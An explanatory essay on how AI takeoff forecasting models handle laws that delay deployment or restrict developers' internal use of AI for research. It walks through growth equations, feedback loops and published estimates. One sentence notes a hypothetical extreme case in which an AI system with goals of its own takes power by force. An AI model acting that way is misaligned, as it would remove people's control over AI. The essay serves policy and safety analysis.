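# Restricting AI deployment and limiting internal AI research in takeoff models

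## What is a takeoff model, and how does deploying AI differ from using it inside a developer?

A takeoff model is a set of equations for forecasting how fast AI will improve once AI systems do much of the research that produces new AI. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to being able to do all of it. Tom Davidson, who wrote the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) for the funder Open Philanthropy, argues that the length of this period matters because a faster takeoff leaves less time to respond to clear evidence of danger. Governments can pass laws to gain time, and a forecaster then has to work out how a given law changes the equations.

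Suppose a law makes an AI developer wait a year before releasing a finished model. The developer's engineers can keep using the model inside the company to write code, run experiments and build a successor, which may also be ready by the time the first model is released.

This law delays only products, but a forecaster might model it with one setting that slows all AI progress. (Modellers call a change imposed from outside their equations an exogenous shock.) The forecast would then show both products and research running a year late, so it would put the successor too far in the future and underestimate how far the developer's own AI has pulled ahead of the public's in the meantime. The same setting would also be wrong for the opposite law, which forbids the developer to use its model for research but leaves sales alone. A delayed product may still slow research, because sales help pay for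 chips, but that effect has its own size and time lag, which a single setting can't represent.

### What goes into a takeoff model and what comes out

In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, for example, the user estimates how much computation it would take to train AI that can do every cognitive task, how much less would be enough for AI that can do 20 percent of them, how spending on chips and research will grow, and how much progress the research will yield. The model then calculates a path of AI progress over time. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can enter their own parameters. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count Davidson's work among the foundations of the economics literature on the subject.

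In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson focuses on the time from AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, with each task weighted by what people earn for doing it. Assuming that AI able to do all of them arrives by 2100, he put about 25 percent on this taking less than a year and about 50 percent on less than three years. He adjusted the model's simulation results by judgement to get these numbers, and he calls them "not robust". They also depend heavily on the inputs. His median estimate was that training AI that can do everything would take 10^36 arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms. If it would take 10^31 instead, the chance that the transition takes less than a year rises to about 40 percent. Other models predict dates, such as the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which predicts when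 AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In Davidson's model, AI progress is growth in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, and that each year algorithms need only a third as much computation as the year before for the same result. If computation grows fourfold and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12 times in a year. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them. At twelvefold annual growth, a developer would achieve that increase in about 3.7 years. If the supply of chips stopped growing and only the algorithms improved,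 it would take about 8.4 years.

The threefold figure is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates ranging from 1.5 times a year, for the initial training of small models, to 10 times a year, for the whole process of building a model. The rate should also change during takeoff, because AI will be doing some of the research. Davidson thought that growth of more than fivefold a year was probable and that a hundredfold was possible, which would produce the same total gain in two years.

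To let the rate change, a model needs an account of where progress comes from. Bio Anchors, the earlier forecast on which Davidson built, simply drew a trend: the computation needed for human-level AI fell at a steady rate, however many researchers were at work. He replaced the trend with a semi-endogenous growth model, which economists use for technical progress in general. Progress in such a model depends on research effort, and each further gain takes more effort than the last, so growth dies away unless the effort keeps growing. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues take from the economist Charles Jones,

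$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

where $A$ is the efficiency of algorithms, $\dot{A}$ the rate at which it rises and $L$ the amount of research labour. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much extra researchers add, and $\beta$ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

If both exponents are 1, a fixed staff adds the same amount of efficiency every year. If efficiency goes from 1 to 2 in the first year, it reaches 3 after the second and 4 after the third, so annual growth falls from 100 percent to 50 and then to 33. To keep doubling efficiency every year, the developer would have to keep doubling its staff. Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have roughly followed this pattern, needing more and more researchers to sustain steady progress.

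AI changes this because $L$ no longer has to consist of people. If AI does all the research and doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, effort grows as fast as difficulty, and growth holds steady instead of tapering off. If the effect is a little stronger, growth accelerates. Neither result depends on customers, because the equation has no term for them.

### Which feedback loops need customers?

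Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. This research feedback loop works first through algorithms. AI systems write and test training code, the developer uses the improved methods to make a better model, and staff use that model in the next round. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, stress that each round can be quick because an improved system can return to research almost immediately. The main delay is training, which Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate takes about three months for a new leading model and much less for improvements to an existing one.

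AI can help improve algorithms inside a developer without any customers using it. Cunningham and colleagues represent this in graphs, with an arrow wherever one quantity helps to produce another. The algorithm loop needs an arrow from AI's capabilities to better algorithms, but not from capabilities to economic output. They also allow for a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while output in the wider economy does not speed up.

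AI can also improve the supply of chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill split this into two loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. It takes many months to manufacture a better design in quantity, and years to build a new factory. Whether a developer has to deploy its AI for these loops to run depends on who does the work. Much of the specialised knowledge belongs to researchers at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so an AI developer would probably have to supply its system to those firms. That counts as deployment, even with only a few customers. A developer that designs its own chips could keep part of the work in-house.

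The revenue loop cannot run without customers. AI earns money, the money buys computing power, and the computing power trains and runs better AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build their growth model on the same two loops, a technological one among fields of research and an economic one in which higher output finances more research. The economic loop can operate across a whole economy or within one company's finances, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that the company version is under way.

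However, they add that the leading developers fund their spending more from outside investment than from current sales, which weakens the link between sales and spending. A developer with patient investors could go a year without a new product and still buy its chips on schedule, as long as the investors believed that the sales would come. A law that made them doubt this might shrink the developer's budget before it lost any sales.

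What if there were no customers at all? Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the developer adds no people and no chips. When they set the effect of AI's capabilities on economic output to zero, every term for the economic loops drops out and this remains:

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

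Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. The term on the left measures how past progress in algorithms helps or hinders further progress. The product represents the algorithm loop, in which better algorithms lead to more capable AI ($C$), which leads to new algorithms. So a complete ban on sales would deprive the developer of revenue and could slow its research substantially, but it would not by itself stop the loop. The ban could still weaken the loop indirectly, because a shortage of computing power for experiments may shrink the elasticities. Cunningham and colleagues list such a shortage as a possible bottleneck.

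### Deployment, internal use and training

Deployment means making an AI system available to customers or to the public. Internal use means a developer using its own AI systems within the company, especially for AI research. Training is the computation that produces a model or changes an existing one.

Many authors call internal use "internal deployment". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". The word "exclusively" fits a model that the developer has not released. But engineers keep using a model for research after it goes on sale, and a rule with this wording might stop covering that research use on release day.

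A legislator can aim at any of these activities and leave the others alone.

| Activity | A rule aimed at it | What the developer may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The developer must wait a year before it sells a new model | Use the model to build its successor |
| Internal use | Outside evaluators must test a model before staff may use it | Train new models with human researchers and with AI systems that have passed |
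| Training | No training run may exceed a set amount of computation | Use existing models to look for better algorithms |

The waiting period and the ceiling on training are made-up examples, but Chan and colleagues think policymakers should consider the test before internal use, among other measures. The ceiling limits physical computation, so effective compute could still grow as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the best model under the ceiling would have three times the effective compute a year later.

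Developers were using models internally well before release, even when no law delayed the release. OpenAI had GPT-4 available inside the company for six months before the public got it. This is one of the few cases Stix and colleagues could document, since companies publish little about their internal use. By 2026 that use included AI research. Chan and colleagues quote a statement from OpenAI that agents able to run code help train, evaluate and secure the company's future models.

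With a six-month head start and the twelvefold annual growth of the earlier example, a developer could by release day train a model with about 3.5 times the effective compute of the one it is releasing. If the imaginary law delays release by another year while research continues unhindered, the factor rises to about 42. The customers' delay is 12 months in both the crude forecast and the careful one, but only the careful one includes this 42-fold gap.

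### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson names two speeds that the crude forecast combines. Capabilities takeoff is how fast AI's abilities grow as they approach and pass the human level. Impact takeoff is how fast AI's effects on the world grow, which can vary by domain.

His main measure, the time from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks, is a measure of capabilities. It counts the tasks that AI could "readily" do, meaning that using AI for them would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. A task counts even if nobody has deployed AI to do it. He measures impact by economic output, for example the time it takes for annual growth to rise from 5 to 20 percent, and warns that his impact figures leave out various possible delays.

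Those delays could be long. In 2023 Davidson guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, but about ten years to go from actually doing 20 percent to actually doing more than 95 percent. He expected the second step to take longer because new technologies usually spread slowly, workers and organisations that stand to lose out will resist, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions. The ten-year estimate assumes that developers can make the systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. He was not confident that AI's effects would lag behind its abilities, and his full report describes how either could change faster. If rules keep capable AI out of the economy and then loosen over decades, its abilities will grow faster than its effects. If the barriers instead hold until very advanced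 AI gets past them all at once, the effects will arrive more suddenly than the abilities did. In his extreme case, regulation prevents almost any economic impact until an AI system with goals of its own takes power by force.

Davidson expected hardly any gap between AI's capabilities and its impact on AI research. He expected "regulation to apply less strongly in AI R&D" than in the general economy, and thought developers would have more reason to use their systems there, especially on software. In a footnote, he also reasoned that AI researchers know their own tasks best and face fewer barriers in their own workflows, where they have no outside buyer to persuade.

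Davidson states this as an expectation. He did not survey any laws or derive it from his model. It was a sensible guess about how regulators behave, since a product on sale is easier to see than a program running in a company's own data centre, but regulators can decide to inspect data centres too. A forecaster who builds the guess into a model as a fixed feature will get the wrong answer for any law written to restrict research.

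Later work partly supports the guess. Chan and colleagues found in 2026 that existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or fail to specify what developers should report, though requiring reports is a much weaker demand than limiting use. Evidence against the guess comes from Stix and colleagues, who reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. They thought a reader could interpret "deploy" in most of these texts broadly enough to include more than public or commercial release.

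## How does the Full Takeoff Model separate AI in the economy from AI in research?

The equations in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model treat the economy and research separately, so a user could in principle block AI in one and allow it in the other. In his published simulations, however, Davidson switches AI on in both at once, and the equations do not include his guess that regulators would mostly leave AI research alone. He also sets the growth of research budgets in advance, so research in the model would keep most of its funding even if nobody bought an AI product.

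### Three production functions

The Full Takeoff Model has three production functions, which are equations that calculate output from inputs such as workers and machines. Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that they represent the production of goods and services, research on hardware (AI chips) and research on software (algorithms). Each uses physical capital, human labour and effective compute, which runs the AI systems that do part of the work.

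The model advances in time steps, and each step repeats the same calculations:

1. Multiply the efficiency of algorithms, the computation that a dollar buys and the dollars spent. The product is the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Work out which tasks an AI system trained on that scale can do.
3. Divide people, capital and AI among the three activities and calculate what each produces.
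4. Update the inputs. Software research makes algorithms more efficient, hardware research makes computation cheaper, and a larger economy supplies more capital and more money for chips.

The next step starts from the new values. Labour and the economy's general productivity follow paths that the modeller sets from outside.

Davidson converts research into progress using the semi-endogenous growth model described earlier, fitted to past data. He estimates that each time the total research ever done on software doubles, algorithmic efficiency doubles about 1.25 times. For hardware, he estimates that each doubling of total research gives about five doublings of computation per dollar. The software figure is uncertain, and he varies it from 0.8 to 5 in his simulations.

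Davidson's best guess is that AI needs 10^32 operations of training to perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks and 10^36 to perform all of them. He fills in the other percentages with what he calls a "pretty hacky method". Before AI can take over a task, there must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion. This requirement rarely delays automation in the simulations. At Davidson's best-guess values, the world could run about 10 trillion copies of the first AI system able to do every cognitive task. Once AI takes over a task, the model immediately moves the people who did it to the remaining tasks.

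Research has some advantages over the rest of the economy in this model. Its tasks need slightly less training, so AI may already do 40 percent of research tasks when it can do 20 percent of those in the economy. Physical equipment also limits research less. Davidson guesses that an unlimited number of AI workers with no new equipment would raise economic output about sixfold, but hardware research about a hundredfold. (In software research, the scarce equipment is the computers that run experiments.)

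Hardware research also has to wait for the manufacturing delays described earlier.

### Ability to automate and actual use

Davidson's milestones, such as "AI could readily automate 20 percent of tasks", depend on what AI could do, whether or not organisations use it. "Readily" allows up to a year for adjustment, and "automate" requires enough computing power to replace everyone doing those tasks. Davidson estimates that AI at the 20 percent milestone could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if organisations used it wherever that was profitable.

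In the *Takeoff speeds report* model, AI takes over each task as soon as it can, and output rises. The model leaves out the delays described earlier, such as regulation and resistance from incumbents.

The omission distorts Davidson's economic figures most. Five years before full automation, the median doubling time of world output in the simulations is 8.4 years. One year before, it is 0.7 years. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he warns that growth rates like these are very likely too high.

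Delays would also affect how fast AI's abilities grow, because early systems would start helping with research later. Davidson expected this effect to be modest, for the reasons given earlier. He also noted that delays could speed up AI's impact. If a weak system waits five years before people use it and a much better one waits only a year, their effects arrive four years closer together than the systems did.

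In his final forecast, Davidson made takeoff about 30 percent longer to account for ordinary friction. He did not account for an unusually large effort to slow down, such as delaying deployment by more than six months out of caution about catastrophic risks. Therefore, neither his simulations nor his adjusted forecast covers the year-long waiting period in the previous section's imaginary law.

### How much does AI in the economy add to growth?

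Davidson's report contains a simplified version of the equations that leaves out some bottlenecks and is easy to work by hand. For hardware research it is

$$I_H = K^{\alpha}\,L^{(1-\alpha)(1-f)}\,C^{(1-\alpha)f}$$

where $I_H$ is the amount of research work done in a year, $K$ is physical capital, $L$ is human labour and $C$ is the effective compute that runs AI. The number $f$ is the share of cognitive tasks that AI has taken over. The exponent $\alpha$ is the weight of physical capital, which Davidson puts at 0.3 for hardware research.

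About half of the world's income goes to human labour, so for the economy as a whole a weight of 0.5 is reasonable. Total output $Y$ is then

$$Y = K^{0.5}\,L^{0.5(1-f)}\,C^{0.5f}$$

If AI does no cognitive tasks, $f$ is 0 and $C$ drops out, and if it does all of them, $f$ is 1 and $L$ drops out. In between, people and AI share the half of the weight that is not on capital.

When quantities multiply like this, the growth rate of the result is the sum of their growth rates, each multiplied by its exponent:

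$$g_Y = 0.5\,g_K + 0.5(1-f)\,g_L + 0.5f\,g_C$$

The last term is AI's contribution. Writing $g$ for the growth rate of effective compute, it comes to $0.5 \cdot f \cdot g$. If AI does 20 percent of tasks and effective compute grows by 100 percent a year, AI adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10 percentage points to annual growth. Without AI automation, the model's economy grows by about 3 percent. (These are continuous rates, at which 100 percent means growth by a factor of 2.7 over a year. The formula also holds $f$ fixed, so it leaves out the extra growth that comes as AI takes over more tasks.)

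Suppose a law now bans deployment outright. The modeller sets $f$ to zero in the equation for output, and AI's 10 points disappear. But software research has its own equation and its own $f$. Davidson's simplified version has no physical capital in it at all:

$$I_S = L^{1-f}\,C^{f}$$

AI's contribution to the growth of software research is therefore $f \cdot g$, without a factor of 0.5. If AI does 40 percent of research tasks and could do 20 percent of tasks in the economy, it adds 40 points to the growth of research work. The ban does not change this equation.

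The ban also slows research by reducing its funding. In Davidson's model, spending on the largest training run is a share of world output, so each point of economic growth lost takes a point off the growth of that spending. Losing 10 points therefore lowers the growth of effective compute from 100 percent a year to 90, and AI's contribution to software research falls from 40 points to 36. A smaller economy would also provide less physical capital for hardware research. These are hand calculations for a single moment in takeoff, and the loss would be larger later on. At $f$ = 0.5 in the economy, the ban would remove 25 points of economic growth.

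Hardware research is harder to classify, because the model's three production functions do not exactly match the legal distinction between deployment and internal use. Supplying AI to chip firms such as Nvidia counts as deployment, so modelling a strict ban would also require reducing $f$ in the hardware equation, except for chips that the developer designs itself.

### When does AI outweigh rising human investment?

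Research and spending grow during takeoff partly because of AI and partly because companies and governments hire more researchers and buy more chips. Davidson asks at what share of tasks AI starts to contribute more to this growth than the added researchers and chips do, again with effective compute growing by 100 percent a year.

| What grows | Yearly growth from human investment | AI's contribution | Share of tasks at which they are equal |
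|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 25% | $f$ × 100% | 0.25 |
| Hardware research | 17% | 0.7 × $f$ × 100% | 0.24 |
| Spending on computation | 22% | 0.5 × $f$ × 100% | 0.44 |

Davidson rounds these to about 25 percent for both kinds of research and 45 percent for spending. The difference comes mainly from the weight of physical capital. AI can take over all software research in the simplified equation, but only half the work in the economy. If capital had the same 0.5 weight in software research, AI would have to do half the research tasks before its contribution matched human investment.

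AI's direct help with research becomes important earlier in takeoff than the extra money it brings in through economic growth. The gap is wider because research tasks have lower training requirements. AI may be able to do more than 25 percent of research tasks before it can do 20 percent of tasks in the economy, when its economic contribution is still less than half of what rising investment provides. On these assumptions, an early ban on deployment would remove the weaker of the two effects.

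The thresholds are rough. Tasks that only people can do slow progress more in the full model than in the simplified equations, and Davidson suggests in a footnote that about 35 percent would be more realistic for software research. The full model uses a constant elasticity of substitution, a fixed number for how easily a lot of work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. Davidson uses his best guess for that number to limit how much automation raises output.

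Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks. People can now concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each, so output doubles if AI merely keeps pace. If AI does its own half in unlimited quantity, output can rise by a further factor of four, for a total of eight. In general, the increase lies between

$$\frac{1}{1-f} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{(1-f)^3}$$

Davidson applies the same reasoning to research to calculate the research speed-up, which is how many times faster research goes with AI help than with human researchers alone. The formula gives a speed-up of 1.25 to 1.95 at 20 percent automation and 1.7 to 4.6 at 40 percent. The value within each range depends on how many AI systems the developer assigns to research. The speed-up applies only to the moment of automation, because later gains take more effort.

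### What do the published results measure?

Davidson published several estimates of the length of takeoff, again measured from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks.

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Toy model without AI automation | 8 years |
| Full model with human investment only | 12 years |
| Full model with AI automation | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 2.9 years |
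| Median on the later project page | 3.6 years |

In the toy model, effective compute has to grow 10,000-fold, or by four factors of ten. Developers gain one factor of ten by using a larger share of the world's chips for a single training run. The other three come from more chips, better chips and better algorithms, at about 0.4 factors of ten a year, which takes roughly 8 years. The full model adds complications that lengthen this to 12 years, such as the time before new chips make up much of the world's stock. AI automation then shortens it to 5 years.

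AI works in software research, hardware research and the wider economy in the 5-year run, and in none of them in the 12-year run. The seven-year difference therefore measures the effect of banning every productive use of AI, including use inside the developer, rather than the most that a ban on deployment could add.

The 8-year result can be misread in the same way. Davidson describes it as the speed of takeoff if nobody "actually deployed the AIs in the real world, and just used them for demos". His use of "deployed" includes research, so a developer that withheld its AI from customers but used it to write training code would still be deploying it.

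A ban that exempted all research should give a result between 5 and 12 years. The hand calculation above suggests a figure closer to 5, if research funding continues.

Davidson noticed that a much simpler calculation gives almost the same speed-up as the simulation. Let $x$ be the distance left to full automation, starting at 1 and ending at 0. Without AI's help, $x$ falls at a constant speed of 1. With AI's help the speed is $1/x$, so progress is twice as fast at the halfway point. Takeoff begins when AI can do 20 percent of tasks, at $x$ = 0.8. Without help, the rest of the journey takes 0.8 units of time. With help, it takes

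$$\int_0^{0.8} x\,dx = \frac{0.8^2}{2} = 0.32$$

which is 2.5 times shorter. Davidson's simulations also show a reduction of about 2.5 times. The agreement makes the result easier to understand, but the calculation has one $x$ for everything AI does. It can't show how much of the reduction comes from research and how much from the economy.

The 2.9-year median comes from a Monte Carlo analysis, which ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges that Davidson considered plausible. Takeoff took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. The median is shorter than 5 years for two reasons. In the typical run, effective compute has to grow about 2,000-fold instead of 10,000-fold, which shortens takeoff to about 4 years. In many runs, research is also much easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which shortens takeoff further,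 to about 3 years.

That last reduction is the closest Davidson comes to separating the two uses. When AI can do research tasks long before it can do other jobs, it has already accelerated AI progress by the time takeoff begins. These runs change what AI can do, but AI still enters the economy as soon as it is good enough, so they can't show what happens when a law keeps it out.

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives the longer median of 3.6 years. Its median date for automating all cognitive work is 2045, while Davidson's summary gives 2043. Both differences are small compared with the spread of the simulation results.

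Davidson also tested how much each input matters by moving it from a cautious value to an aggressive one while holding the others fixed. The training needed for full automation affected takeoff speed most, followed by the gap between that and the training needed for 20 percent automation. The ease of automating research relative to the economy ranked fifth on his list of seven. None of the seven inputs blocks AI in the economy while leaving it in research. Epoch AI, which programmed the model, describes four sets of results on the project's website: two Monte Carlo analyses, a test of which inputs matter, and a side-by-side comparison of scenarios. It does not describe any of them as a run with AI only in research.

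### Where does the money for research come from?

Such a run would still have a problem with how the model treats investment. Davidson assumes that at some point investors, governments and technology companies "wake up" to what AI could be worth, and that investment then grows much faster. In the model this happens when AI could readily automate 6 percent of tasks (a footnote in the same summary says 3 percent). Because the trigger depends on what AI can do, a law that prevented every sale up to then would not delay the wake-up unless it also slowed AI progress.

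After the wake-up, spending on software research grows by 25 percent a year instead of 20, and spending on hardware research grows by 17 percent instead of about 4. Spending on the largest training run grows by about 97 percent a year while developers can still claim a larger share of the world's chips. After that, it grows by 22 percent a year, along with the supply of chips.

Davidson got the 22 percent by estimating how fast the world could make chips if money were no obstacle, not by looking at sales of AI. He considered how quickly the chip manufacturer TSMC had increased its revenue, how quickly countries expanded munitions production in the Second World War and how long it takes to build a chip factory, and took a figure in the middle. He describes his investment estimates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

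This is a reasonable way to model a boom in which everyone wants more chips than the factories can supply. It is much less suited to a ban on deployment, which might make money the obstacle. In the Open Philanthropy summary, Davidson says he does not model anyone's incentive to invest, and he calls the assumptions he uses instead "hacky". He suggests that the extra investment could come from AI companies reinvesting what their products earn, or from outside investors drawn by impressive demonstrations, but he models neither in detail. A ban on deployment would cut off the earnings but might leave the demonstrations, and the model's single growth rate doesn't distinguish between the two sources.

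The model would by itself calculate only the loss of money from slower economic growth. To represent lost revenue, the user has to enter a lower rate of investment. Suppose the user thinks that a ban would cut the growth of spending on chips from 22 percent a year to 10. After five years, spending would be 1.65 times its starting level instead of 3 times, a shortfall of 45 percent. The model could then calculate how that shortfall affects research, but the 10 percent would be the user's own guess about how investors react.

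The assumption also becomes harder to defend as takeoff goes on. Davidson estimated that annual investment in AI was tens of billions of dollars when he wrote, which large technology companies and their investors could afford without much revenue from AI. His model lets spending on a single training run rise to about 1 percent of world output, or roughly $1 trillion, although the simulations usually reach full automation before that. Investors might fund a few years of research based on demonstrations, but they would be much less likely to fund trillion-dollar training runs if the law forbade developers to sell the results.

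A more general objection to changing the inputs one at a time is that the model treats each as a separate setting, while a single event in the real world can move several of them. A law that kept AI out of most workplaces could reduce the demand for chips, make investors more cautious and push developers towards smaller models that are cheaper to run. Davidson's Monte Carlo analysis does link some inputs. For example, in runs where spending on software research grows quickly, spending on hardware research tends to as well. But the main links he lists do not connect investment with how widely businesses use AI, and they could hardly do so, because the model has no separate measure of use.

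The wake-up date has a similar weakness. The user enters the training needed for 20 percent and for 100 percent of tasks, and the model extrapolates down to the 6 percent that triggers the wake-up. If the user raises the 100 percent figure and leaves the 20 percent figure unchanged, the extrapolation lowers the training needed for the easiest tasks. The wake-up and the rise in investment then come sooner, even though the user has learned nothing new about the easy tasks and sales in the model have not increased.

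## What do later models do with deployment and internal use?

Models published since Davidson's give opposite results for a ban on deployment. In those that cover the whole economy, a permanent ban would end AI research because nobody would have a reason to pay for it. In those that cover only AI research, a ban would change nothing unless the user lowered the forecast of computing power by hand. Both results come from what the modellers put into their equations, not from evidence about how developers behave.

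### Research in GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates the world economy as AI takes over its tasks. An imaginary planner makes all the decisions, dividing each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research, and splitting computing power between training AI and running it. The planner's only aim is to maximize people's consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. A law that made AI less useful could change research budgets in GATE because the planner chooses them, whereas in the Full Takeoff Model the modeller sets their growth in advance.

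The accompanying paper, *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), has this equation for software research:

$$\frac{\dot{S}}{S} = \theta\,S^{-\phi}\,I^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency $S$, and $I$ is the money spent on software research. The exponent $\phi$ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, $\lambda$ sets how much extra spending helps, and $\theta$ scales the result to match recent growth. Hardware research follows an equation of the same form.

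Erdil and colleagues used money as the input to this equation to avoid tracking human or AI research labour, and they argue that money becomes a more relevant measure as AI replaces people in research. AI labour therefore does no AI research in GATE. Better AI helps research only by making the economy richer and giving the planner more reason to spend.

Other forecasters have had trouble seeing how GATE treats AI research. The tasks in GATE's published equations produce ordinary economic output. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead describes GATE as splitting AI research into tasks that AI gradually takes over, as Davidson's model does. Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *Comments from Ryan*, his review of the GATE paper for Epoch AI, that he didn't have a good understanding of how the model accounted for better AI speeding up research.

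In GATE, the exponent $\lambda$ sets how strongly research spending affects the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and its default value is 0.14. If a ban on deployment halved the software research budget, it would multiply that growth by 0.5^0.14, or about 0.91. The model's initial growth rate of 70 percent a year would fall to about 64 percent.

Chip purchases are more sensitive to the budget. In GATE, chips cost more the faster the planner expands the supply, so a smaller budget eliminates the most expensive purchases first. If the planner is buying new chips equal to half the existing stock each year, halving the chip budget reduces purchases by about 29 percent.

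The default $\lambda$ of 0.14 is 0.4 times 0.35. The 0.4 is an estimate of how much extra human work speeds up improvements to the chess program Stockfish, and the 0.35 is for how much research labour extra money buys. The default therefore assumes that research money is spent on hiring people. Once AI can do the research, a developer could buy more of it by renting more chips, so $\lambda$ should probably rise. A user can enter a higher value, up to 1, but it then applies throughout the simulation.

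### What a deployment ban would do in GATE

AI affects output in GATE only by doing tasks that people would otherwise do. With the default values, output is

$$Y = A\,T^{0.65}\,K^{0.35}$$

where $K$ is ordinary capital, $A$ is a fixed level of productivity and $T$ combines the work that people and AI do on all tasks. Epoch AI has since written that the larger labour force from widespread AI deployment is what drives explosive growth in a range of standard economic models, and that GATE captures the same mechanism.

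Suppose a law permanently bans AI from the economy. $T$ then contains only people's work, so more computing power can't raise output. Spending on chips or AI research would only take money from consumption or ordinary capital, so the planner spends nothing on them. With $I$ at zero, the research equation gives zero growth and algorithms stop improving. The only purpose of AI research in GATE is to supply the economy with AI workers, so even a rich planner would stop, and the lost output has little to do with the decision. For the same reason, the planner stops training once AI can do every task at the lowest possible running cost.

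A milder law might let businesses keep using AI for the tasks it already does but forbid any new ones. If AI may do a share $f$ of tasks and the planner assigns unlimited AI workers to them, GATE's default values limit output to

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)^{1.65}}$$

times what it would be without AI, for a given amount of capital. GATE starts with AI doing 10 percent of tasks, so a freeze at that level would limit the gain to 19 percent. At 50 percent, output could be 3.1 times as high. Under the freeze, the planner might still pay for cheaper ways to run AI on the permitted tasks, but would have no reason to train AI for the others.

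A temporary ban would probably slow research much less, because the planner looks ahead. Epoch AI reports that the planner invests heavily before AI produces much of value. With the default values, AI development immediately takes 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI itself calls unrealistic. A planner that spends so much in advance would be unlikely to stop because the returns came a year later.

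During the ban, the planner could also switch computing power from running AI to training it, the only other use for computing power in GATE. Greenblatt points out that the model doesn't set aside any for research experiments, although he believes developers spend more on those than on training or on running AI for useful work.

Erdil and colleagues suggest several policies that users can simulate: subsidies or taxes on AI research, limits on the size of training runs, and taxes on chips. None of these keeps a finished AI system off the market. They mention that a future version might include rules against automating certain occupations, such as lawyers and judges. They also acknowledge that a model with a single planner can't show how competition affects a company's decision to withhold an AI system or release it sooner.

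One optional setting comes closer by making the planner uncertain whether AI will ever get beyond some share of tasks. The planner then tends to invest less, or later. A user could treat this uncertainty as fear of a future ban, but AI always achieves full automation in the end under this setting, so the ban never arrives. The setting could therefore help estimate how much the threat of a law discourages investment, but not the law's effects once it is in force.

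A law against internal use would have no effect in GATE, because no AI does research there. One would expect the reverse for a real developer, which could lose much of its research speed under such a law but could keep its AI researchers working under a ban on deployment. GATE is more useful for studying the financial side of the problem. Greenblatt thought it better than earlier models at representing how AI automation generates money and how that money pays for new chip factories. Even there, Epoch AI recommends GATE for understanding the general dynamics of automation and considers its numbers much less reliable.

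### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model to forecast how far AI can automate software research at a leading AI developer and how much that speeds up the research. The equations stay the same throughout, but the project divides the forecast into three stages because different factors drive progress in each.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The forecast starts from the time horizon, the evaluation organisation METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete, based on the time a person would need. The project extends the trend to the length at which it guesses AI could replace a developer's entire coding staff. It then adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing power or staff, which would delay this point, and for AI's help with research, which would bring it closer. The user can also choose whether each doubling of the time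 horizon takes less effort than the one before.

A developer with automated coders still needs someone with research taste, the project's term for skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results. The second stage lasts until AI matches the best human researcher's taste and can do all of the developer's software research without people. This stage is shorter if AI already has good taste when it takes over coding, or if its taste improves quickly. A shortage of computing power makes it longer, because automated coders can write experiments faster than the developer's chips can run them.

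From then on, AI improves itself without human researchers. Ideas keep getting harder to find, while AI keeps getting better at choosing which to pursue. If its taste improves fast enough, each doubling of AI's abilities takes less time than the last, even if the developer adds no chips. Otherwise the acceleration fizzles out, and further progress has to wait for more computing power. The project's simulations include both outcomes, and in some of them AI goes from matching the best researcher to superintelligence within months. (Superintelligence here means AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional.)

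The AI Futures Project's model has no step in which anyone buys the AI. It does not model the automation of the general economy, hardware research or chip production, and the project describes no equation in which sales pay for computing power. The supply of computing power follows a path set outside the feedback loop. The project considered money when setting that path, since it expects that limits on investment, chip production and energy may slow the growth of computing power, but the simulation doesn't recalculate the path when a developer loses its customers.

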